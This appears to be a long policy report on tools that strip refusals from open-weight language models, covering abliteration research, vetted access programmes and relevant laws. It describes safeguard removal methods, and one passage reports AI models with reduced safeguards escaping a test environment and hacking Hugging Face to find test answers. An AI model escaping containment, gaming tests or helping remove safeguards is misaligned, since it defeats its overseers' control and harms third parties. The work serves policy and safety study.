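If attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, the first wave prevented about 2 to 5 percent of a year's attacks. This is probably an overestimate, since Vu and colleagues note that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

The seizures hurt the businesses they targeted. Sites that came back under new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before, and 23 of the first 48 seized never returned. Yet the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because customers found new booters or other methods.

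Earlier restrictions by private companies had similar results. Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, banned booter advertisements in 2016, and sellers scattered to chat channels. PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, which cut their revenue sharply until they switched to cryptocurrency.

One of the cheapest measures did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, though the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Many customers had wrongly believed that booters were legal, so a warning could change their minds. A warning would presumably do less to deter someone who already knows that what they plan to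 do is a crime.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for its Exchange email server, which Chinese state hackers were already attacking. Eight days later a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The code needed some corrections to work. GitHub removed it within hours, saying that its rules forbade exploits for flaws under active attack.

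Some researchers accused Microsoft of using GitHub to protect its own product and noted that a patch was already available. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who had helped stop a worldwide ransomware outbreak in 2017, defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers remained unpatched. He added that GitHub had also taken down exploits for other companies' software.

The removal gained defenders very little time. Another researcher published a similar exploit that weekend, and the security firm ESET had already found at least ten hacking groups attacking the flaw without needing Jang's code. Those groups were skilled, though, and a public exploit mattered more to the less capable criminals who had not yet joined in. Delaying them by even a few days could have given some administrators time to install the patch.

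After consulting its users, GitHub published a new policy in June 2021 that expressly allows security research that people could misuse, including exploits and malware samples. The policy presumes that those who post such research mean well. It forbids using GitHub itself to support an attack that is causing technical harm, for example by having malware fetch its code from there. During widespread attacks, GitHub may also restrict specific content, though it prefers to try requiring a login before it resorts to removal. The person who posted the content can appeal, and code removed during the attacks can be restored once they have passed.

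## Research and defence that use models without refusals

The fourth premise is that the harm a rule prevents would exceed the loss to research and speech. Copyright law and hacking-tool laws both discouraged some lawful research. The loss from a rule on removal tools would depend on who needs a model without refusals and whether they could still get one if the public tools disappeared.

### Lawful uses

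Developers use models without refusals to find out how dangerous a release could become. If a model refuses during a test, the result reveals little about what it could do for someone who removes the refusals. OpenAI therefore retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful uses and tested them. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested a copy of a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed, and that the copy complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The security firm Alice abliterated six families of models itself and compared their responses.

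Research on how refusal works also requires removing it. Arditi and colleagues had to suppress refusal to find out what controls it, and Fafuła needed model copies with refusal removed to measure the side effects of editing.

People who build safety filters need examples of the text a filter should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden text, which language models wrote from a set of rules. A model that refused to write the forbidden examples could not have supplied that part of the training data. Anthropic can run its own models without refusals, but a university group building a similar filter may need a model whose safety training has been removed.

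Security testers want models that will reproduce an attack, and the company Abliteration sells access to such models. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without refusals can also help catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that law enforcement may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks, though he gave no example of a force that does. NCITE's demonstration for members of Congress is the best-documented use in counter-terrorism.

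Fiction may be the most common lawful use of models without refusals. Most of the browser-based services that Lin and colleagues found offered erotic role-play, and several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. A novelist writing about a poisoner might also want such a model, but there is little evidence of how many do.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with leading models run by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would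 usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attacker had been a group of its own models. It had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure how well the models could hack (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's test and the defence against the intrusion therefore both involved lawful work that refusals would obstruct, but the test also caused the intrusion.

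The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng took the incident as proof that open models make cyber defence easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would put more effort into responsible use than into making the tool safe. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf went further in the Financial Times in September, calling for open-weight models built specifically for defence to be in wide use before the next attack, according to 鲍 in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*.

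The incident is good evidence for open-weight models but much weaker evidence for removal tools, because nobody has reported that Hugging Face used one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's own safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Wolf described the model as a version of GLM-5.2 built by Nvidia that let the staff set their own guardrails. The disclosure and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) instead name GLM-5.2 itself. The staff may have faced fewer refusals than an ordinary user would, but they didn't need Heretic for that.

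A newer model could refuse to help a defender. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests. Z.ai said it designed these protections to allow authorised security testing. If they blocked an investigator who was responding to an attack, the investigator would have a good reason to remove the model's refusals, or could go back to a saved copy of GLM-5.2.

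The incident can also be read as showing that Hugging Face needed vetted access rather than an open model. OpenAI already had a programme that reduces refusals for verified defenders, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. The programme covers analysing malware and writing rules to detect attacks, which is close to what Hugging Face's staff were trying to do. If they had enrolled in June, an OpenAI model would probably have analysed the log for them. But they would have had to send the stolen credentials outside the company, to OpenAI, whose models had stolen them.

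Hugging Face's advice fits both readings. The company recommends that defenders vet a capable model that they can run on their own machines before an incident, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face makes money from open models and OpenAI from closed ones, so each had a reason to prefer its own remedy. Neither has said how long the refusals delayed the staff before they switched models.

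### What vetted defenders get

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares. When an ordinary user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless alternative, but it gives a verified defender the exploit. It still refuses to run the exploit against a live server for that defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised testing, will do so.

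OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be more capable. It is therefore close to a model with its safety training removed, except that OpenAI knows who is using it and can monitor them.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November, outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI said that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. Open-weight models have been several months behind the best closed ones on security work, so testers whom OpenAI admits will usually have little use for an open-weight model stripped of its safety training. Mosk's study of Anthropic's Glasswing programme also suggests that vetted access works, since attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws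 that participating firms disclosed. A ban on removal tools would therefore do little to hinder defenders with vetted access.

The drawback for members is that OpenAI supervises their use. In late October OpenAI told some members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Members objected that they would be training a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. OpenAI also warns that it may limit its most permissive models where it keeps no record of the requests. A security firm that has promised its clients not to share their data may find those terms hard to accept.

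### Private versions and outside testers

Developers can keep versions without refusals for their own research, so some of this work could continue under a ban on public tools. The July intrusion showed that keeping such versions is risky too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion to several things besides reduced safeguards, including training that had rewarded cheating and test problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems that the escaped models discussed with one another were among those 198. The incident is therefore weak evidence that removing refusals by itself makes a model attack anyone.

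OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments further, restricting internet access and tightening control of the weights. An amateur who gives a model without refusals full access to a home computer will probably take none of those precautions. The case for leaving some experiments to well-equipped laboratories grows stronger as open-weight models get better at working unsupervised.

Governments also test models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI has tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI lists one of those tests among several in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. Such agreements are a good way to find out whether a closed model is dangerous, but they help scientists with other questions much less, because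 government staff and the developer decide what to test.

Private evaluators have met the same difficulty. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company named four organisations in November, but Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December one of the four, Apollo Research, said that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of their four-month project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against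 users. A researcher who has downloaded a model can examine any part of it without asking the developer.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join OpenAI's programme, but they mostly get the middle level of access. OpenAI first offered its more permissive models to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and a student with no record of security work will find it harder to qualify for them. Anthropic was stricter. Only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), though Anthropic said in June that it would keep adding more (Insurance Journal, 2026). Z.ai used this exclusivity to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced defensive tools.

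A government can also cut off foreign researchers' access to hosted models, as the American export order of June 2026 did for two Anthropic models. The order would not have interrupted the work of a German or Kenyan researcher using a downloaded model.

The largest gap in Trusted Access for Cyber is that it covers only computer security, so it is no use to someone studying how a model might assist a terrorist. It also gives users a model's answers but not its weights. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction through any of OpenAI's three levels of access, because they had to read and change the model's internal activity. A broad ban would therefore probably do the most harm to researchers who study the models themselves and work outside the companies that build them.

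### Research on resisting removal

Published work on removing refusals has led other researchers to look for ways to make refusals last. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained small models to give long explanations when they refused, aiming to spread the signal for refusal more widely so that no single edit would remove it. To test this, they had to abliterate both these models and ordinary ones. Refusal rates fell by at most 10 percent in the models trained to explain their refusals, compared with 70 to 80 percent in the ordinary models.

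It matters that people other than the inventors can attack a defence. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences against hostile retraining that had done well in their inventors' tests. Small changes to the attack defeated them. Without such checks, a developer could release a dangerous model believing that its refusals were permanent. Young's comparison of older and newer models also required several removal methods.

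A law that forbade only the supply of one-command tools would slow this research without stopping it. Researchers could still read the papers and write their own code with general analysis libraries, as they did before Heretic existed. They would lose a shared tool for comparing defences, and small groups would have to spend time rebuilding it. A law against making or possessing models stripped of their refusals would harm research far more, because it would forbid the experiments. Legislators could exempt research, but large laboratories with lawyers would find an exemption easier to use than a doctoral student.

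### Account bans and the call for a safe harbour

Most of the evidence of a chilling effect in AI research concerns closed models. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful content, and a safety test may require both. Researchers described the resulting suspensions and bans in the 2024 copyright proceeding.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argued that researchers feared lawsuits and losing their accounts. It also argued that companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute for protecting researchers, because the companies choose who takes part. Under the paper's legal proposal, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Its technical proposal protects researchers' accounts, for example by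 letting universities vouch for researchers in advance and by giving anyone suspended a fair appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

Companies and regulators have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model safety after seeing a draft. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate legally or technically against those who meet the chapter's conditions. The code is voluntary, and each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that other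 firms can adopt. Anthropic uses HackerOne to collect jailbreaks that outside researchers find in its Fable 5 model.

None of these measures was designed for someone who strips the safety training from an open-weight model at home. That person has no account to lose, which is one reason researchers value open weights. A law against removal tools would introduce legal risk into a part of the field that has so far had little of it. The evidence from account bans shows how researchers react to rules in general, but it isn't enough to predict how many would give up work on stripped models, because no such law has yet deterred anyone.

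### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows what share of the people who download stripped models use them for research, defence or fiction. Nor has anyone counted how often guarded models refuse to help defenders, or how many projects researchers have dropped for fear of a ban or a lawsuit. A survey could give a rough count of the dropped projects if researchers named each one and said why it ended, the kind of detail the Register of Copyrights wanted in 2024.

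The value of stripped models to defenders would be easier to measure. Researchers could give the same logs from past intrusions, with credentials removed, to four models: an ordinary hosted model, a hosted model with vetted access, an intact open-weight model and a stripped copy of it. The benefit of stripping would be the stripped copy's score minus the best score among the other three, as in the proposed experiment with novices. Hugging Face in effect ran two parts of this test on a single intrusion. The ordinary hosted models refused much of the work, and Hugging Face completed it with an open-weight model that, as far as is known, had not been stripped. Removing the refusals would have added little or nothing on that task.

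## Laws that already reach tools or models without safeguards

As of early December 2026, Britain, the European Union, China and the United States had no law written specifically for tools that remove a language model's refusals. The closest laws cover tools that make sexual images or strip the labels from AI-generated content. Older laws on helping criminals and on defective products could also apply to the maker of a removal tool, but most of the criminal laws require proof that the maker had specific knowledge or intent.

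### Britain's offence for image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, creates the closest existing offence. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," sexual abuse images of children. The thing can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers a model's weights, a small add-on file and a website. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

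Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the generator. A person charged with possessing or supplying one has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. People charged with making or adapting a generator cannot use this defence, though prosecutors must still show that it was "for use" in creating abuse images. The Budapest Convention is easier on suppliers of hacking tools, because prosecutors must prove that the supplier intended a crime.

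A website operator that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Operators of model-hosting sites therefore have a strong reason to act on complaints but little reason to inspect every upload.

The offence covers the custom models that offenders train on pictures of known victims. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims. The offence almost certainly does not cover Heretic, which works on language models and has no particular connection with abuse images.

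Someone might remove the safety filter from an image model to make adult pornography, and end up with a model that can also make sexual images of children. The factsheet, which isn't law, describes the offence as aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse images, and says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The statute doesn't include the word "specifically" or "primarily", so a court could convict someone who adapted a model for both uses. It would probably need more than the model's ability to produce illegal images to convict someone who wanted only the adult ones.

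The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when section 72 takes effect, and they had not brought it into force by 25 August. Making, possessing or sharing the images was already illegal.

### Tools that make fake nudes

A second British offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", such as fake nude pictures of a real person. The maximum sentence is three years. The offence does not cover possession.

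The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A supplier therefore can't rely on a disclaimer if the program's name, advertising and design all suggest it was made for that use. It is less clear how the test applies to a general image editor that will also undress people when asked, like most of the editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face.

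Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without the subject's consent. Someone who removes an image editor's safety filters and republishes it as a nude generator would find this very hard to prove. This offence is probably as close as British law comes to punishing the removal of safeguards, and it applies only to intimate images.

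Section 77 would apply to people who run or moderate online services intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It carries up to ten years in prison, but ministers had not brought it into force by late August either. A chatbot operator who merely failed to stop abusive role-play would lack that intention.

### Permission to test

A developer who tests whether an image model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

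Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. The power took effect on 29 June, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations and approve particular testers. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. In a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the government justifies leaving these details to officials on the grounds that the conditions are likely to be technical.

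The defence can cover the illegal generator as well as the images it produces. This avoids the gap in American copyright law, whose exemptions do not cover tools. However, the defence does not protect independent researchers who have no official approval.

The list of offences that the defence can cover also leaves out section 99 and all terrorism offences. The defence would therefore not help someone testing whether a stripped language model gives bomb-making instructions. A tester who adapts a model to see whether it makes fake nudes would have to rely on a separate defence for preventing or investigating crime.

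### The European Union's compute threshold

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they built the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose a systemic risk.

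Someone who modifies another company's model could in principle take on a developer's duties. The European Commission suggested in guidelines published in July 2025 that this should happen only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

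Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times stripped with Heretic, shows how far removal tools fall below this threshold. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

A third of that, the threshold, is 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. The newspaper needed at most ten minutes. Even a data-centre chip performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would complete 6 × 10¹⁷ in that time, and the threshold is about 3.5 million times higher.

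Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 was a more expensive job, at about $1,200. If the same chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that pays for 480 hours, or at most 1.7 × 10²¹ calculations. This is also far below the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk, which is about 2,000 times higher.

The Commission based its threshold on computing power, as a rough measure of how much a modification changes a model. This is reasonable for modifications that add abilities, which tend to need a lot of training, but it works badly for removing refusals, which can greatly change what a model will do with very little computing. The Commission describes the threshold as indicative, and the guidelines do not bind courts, so the Commission could adopt a different test without amending the Act.

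For now, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. A company that sells Europeans access to a model stripped of its safety training would have some duties as the provider of an AI system, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but it would not have to restore the model's refusals.

### The European ban on nudifiers

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to amend the AI Act to ban certain sexual uses of AI. The agreement bans supplying an AI system to make child sexual abuse material, or material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or depicts them in sexual activity without their consent. It also bans using a system to make such material, and supplying one without reasonable measures to prevent people from making it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

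The ban on systems without reasonable safety measures goes further than a primary-purpose test, because a supplier could break the ban without wanting anyone to make such images. Releasing a system for free would not avoid the ban, since the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices. The main uncertainty is whether a file of weights is an "AI system" before somebody adds the software needed to use it. If it isn't, the ban would apply to a website that runs an image model with its safeguards removed, but perhaps not to the person who uploaded the weights.

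### Rules on AI labels in China and California

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, are unusual because they restrict tools for removing an AI safeguard. Services must add visible labels to some content and put hidden ones in the file's metadata. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to supply tools or services that help others do so.

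This is the same kind of rule that critics of removal tools want for refusals, but it protects information about where content came from. A model that has lost its refusals can still label everything it produces. The word "maliciously" gives officials some discretion over researchers who remove labels to test how durable they are. The rules set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws.

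California instead regulates the developer and the host. Its AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create, and must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add it. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Companies face a penalty of 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts separately.

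A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also forbids sites from knowingly offering for download a generative system that does not add the required marks. Hugging Face could therefore have to remove an image model because somebody disabled its marking, even if the model refuses every harmful request. The law requires no marks in text, so it has little effect on stripped language models.

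The revocation rule is also hard to apply to open weights. Many open licences are permanent, and a developer who does revoke a licence can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The rule for hosts avoids this problem because a website can remove its own copy.

### The United States

No federal law requires developers to build refusals into their models or forbids anyone to remove them. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, names only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It punishes publication, so supplying the software that made an image does not violate it.

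Several pending bills on the list take the same approach. One would prohibit AI-generated child pornography, and another would increase the penalties for financial crimes that use AI. The Preventing AI Censorship Act, by contrast, would let citizens sue if federal employees pressured an AI company to limit a model's answers in ways that violate the First Amendment. A rule requiring models to refuse questions on political subjects would probably face a challenge under that act.

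The executive branch has relied on voluntary oversight. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's safety review of new models apparently excluded open-weight ones, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. Few details of the programme were public. MacCarthy considered it voluntary in name only, since companies that refused to take part risked export controls or other intervention.

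MacCarthy pointed out that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier, closed version had got into another company's systems during a security test. If the exclusion held, publishing the new version's weights would exempt it from review, even though mistakes are harder to correct after publication.

Opponents of including open models in reviews argue that a review is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replied that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by training it further or by training another model on its answers. This is only partly convincing, because a company can monitor and block attempts on its own servers. A better answer is that reviewers could remove the safeguards from a copy themselves and measure what it can do, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Their findings would remain useful after somebody else removed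 the safeguards.

The voluntary arrangements have since expanded. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Those commitments do not bind the people who modify the companies' models.

### The demonstration for Congress

AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026) describes a closed-door event that the House Committee on Homeland Security held with NCITE in April. Lawmakers from both parties questioned intact models and abliterated ones, whose safeguards had been stripped, without knowing which they were using. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, said afterwards that the models had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb.

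Those answers may have been useless to a bomb-maker. The organisers also described real misuse, including an automated cyberattack by Chinese state-backed hackers. Those hackers used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, so a law against removal tools would not have stopped them.

### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's labelling rules would still apply.

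The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They would place duties mainly on developers. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

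None of the duties that Transformer describes would apply to someone who writes a removal tool, uploads a stripped model or hosts one. The liability in the SAFE AI Act is also poorly suited to most misuse of stripped models, because a model that writes malware on request is doing what its user intended.

The bills could still affect stripped models indirectly. If the MONITOR Act became law, the regulator could refuse to approve an open-weight release because people could easily remove the model's refusals. The power to block a dangerous model might also cover modified copies if the final text treats a copy with different weights as the same model.

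The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply more directly to some people who modify models. It would let people harmed by an AI product sue its developer, and would treat a business that substantially modifies the product as a developer. Removing a model's refusals could well count as a substantial modification.

### Helping a crime

Several general laws could apply to the maker of a removal tool. The table gives the state of mind each one requires.

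| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US aiding and abetting | Helping someone commit a federal crime | Intent to help the crime succeed |
| US ban on teaching about explosives and weapons of mass destruction | Teaching or distributing information on making or using them | Intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |
| US material support for terrorism | Giving help for a terrorist crime, or to a banned foreign group | Knowledge or intent that the help is for such a crime, or knowledge of the group's status or terrorist activity |
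| UK Serious Crime Act 2007 | Doing something that could encourage or assist a crime | Intent to do so, or belief that someone will commit the crime and that the act will help |
| UK Terrorism Act 2006 | Distributing a terrorist publication | Intent to encourage or assist terrorism, or recklessness about doing so |

American courts would probably not convict someone merely for publishing a general removal tool. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales because they knew that some dealers supplied traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a manufacturer does not join in customers' crimes merely by being indifferent to them. A programmer who knows that criminals discuss Heretic on a forum is in a similar position, but would face far greater legal risk after helping a particular forum member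 set up a scam.

Selling access to a stripped model gives the seller more opportunities to learn about customers' plans. American law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a person believes that a crime is very likely and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A prosecutor might try this argument against a service that keeps no record of its customers' requests. Deliberate ignorance would be hard to prove if the service kept no records for ordinary privacy reasons, as many security firms would expect it to.

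British law requires less, because believing that a crime will happen can be enough, even without intending it. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of Omar Sadique, who had sold legal chemicals to drug dealers for diluting cocaine and other drugs. The author of a removal tool, by contrast, doesn't know most of the people who download it. The author would also have a defence if publishing the tool was reasonable. Still, an author who privately wrote that the tool would certainly help fraudsters would be taking a real legal risk.

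Terrorism laws fit removal tools badly because the tools contain no instructions for an attack, but they pose a greater legal risk to users. Under section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, even for someone who isn't planning an attack. Someone who asks a stripped model for bomb-making instructions and saves the reply could therefore commit an offence. Research may be a reasonable excuse, but a court would decide that after the researcher had been charged.

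### Product liability

Product liability law can require a manufacturer to pay for harm without proof that it knew of the danger. New EU rules explicitly cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is treated as its manufacturer, so a company that removes a model's safety training and sells access to the model could be liable.

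Heretic would probably escape these rules, because they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The rules cover death, injury and damage to personal property or data, but not purely financial losses, so a pensioner who lost savings to an automated scam would have no claim under them. A person poisoned with a model's help might have a claim against the company that sold access, but would have to persuade a court that a model sold to answer every request was defective because it answered a dangerous one.

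In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. A claimant who alleges negligence must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, and a criminal's deliberate act may break the causal link between that failure and the harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects hosting sites from many civil claims over material that users upload, but not from federal criminal charges.

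### Enforcement so far

Authorities have acted mainly against commercial image services. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of 16 websites that made fake nudes. By June 2025, ten sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The city did not need a law about AI tools, because the sites sold a service with an obvious illegal use. As with the booters that police seized, the number of closed sites doesn't show how many customers moved elsewhere.

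Britain's regulator Ofcom fined the operator of another nudify site 50,000 pounds in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages, a breach that did not depend on whether the tool itself was legal. Police had no guidance on the new offence until the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October, so it is too early to judge section 99 by its convictions.

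The US Federal Trade Commission used a broader legal theory against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 it accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people, because one feature could write detailed product reviews with little information from the user. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission cancelled the resulting order, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

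## Licences, hosting rules and developers' own measures

Companies can act against models stripped of their safety training without a new law. Developers write the licences for their models, and a few hosting sites decide which modified copies stay online. Developers can also train a model so that removing its refusals exposes fewer dangerous capabilities.

### What a licence can forbid

Anyone who uses Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from Meta, agrees to the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The policy forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to help anyone else do so. A separate term forbids creating malicious code. In August 2026 Meta updated some web addresses in its Llama licence but did not change the terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

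The word "intentionally" in Meta's clause for Llama 4 protects a law firm that weakens the model's refusals by accident while retraining it. The clause has no exception for research, though. A university that removed Llama 4's safety training to study refusal would breach it, as a fraudster would, and would have to rely on Meta not to enforce it.

People who modify a Llama model own their modifications, as between them and Meta, according to a copy of the licence published by the security company CrowdStrike. This gives the maker of a stripped model limited protection, because most of the file is still Meta's work and Meta keeps its rights in that. Meta could sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, though the copyright claim would be weaker while it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

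### Meta's notice to Heretic

In May 2026 a firm acting for Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice. The project then removed all its Llama derivatives from the model collections it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises the project's statement.

Meta's exact claims are not public, as AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes. The obvious basis is the licence's ban on removing safety measures, but Meta could also have relied on its rules about using the Llama name. The case shows that a small project will give way to a letter from a large company, as GitHub did over youtube-dl, but not that Meta would have won in court.

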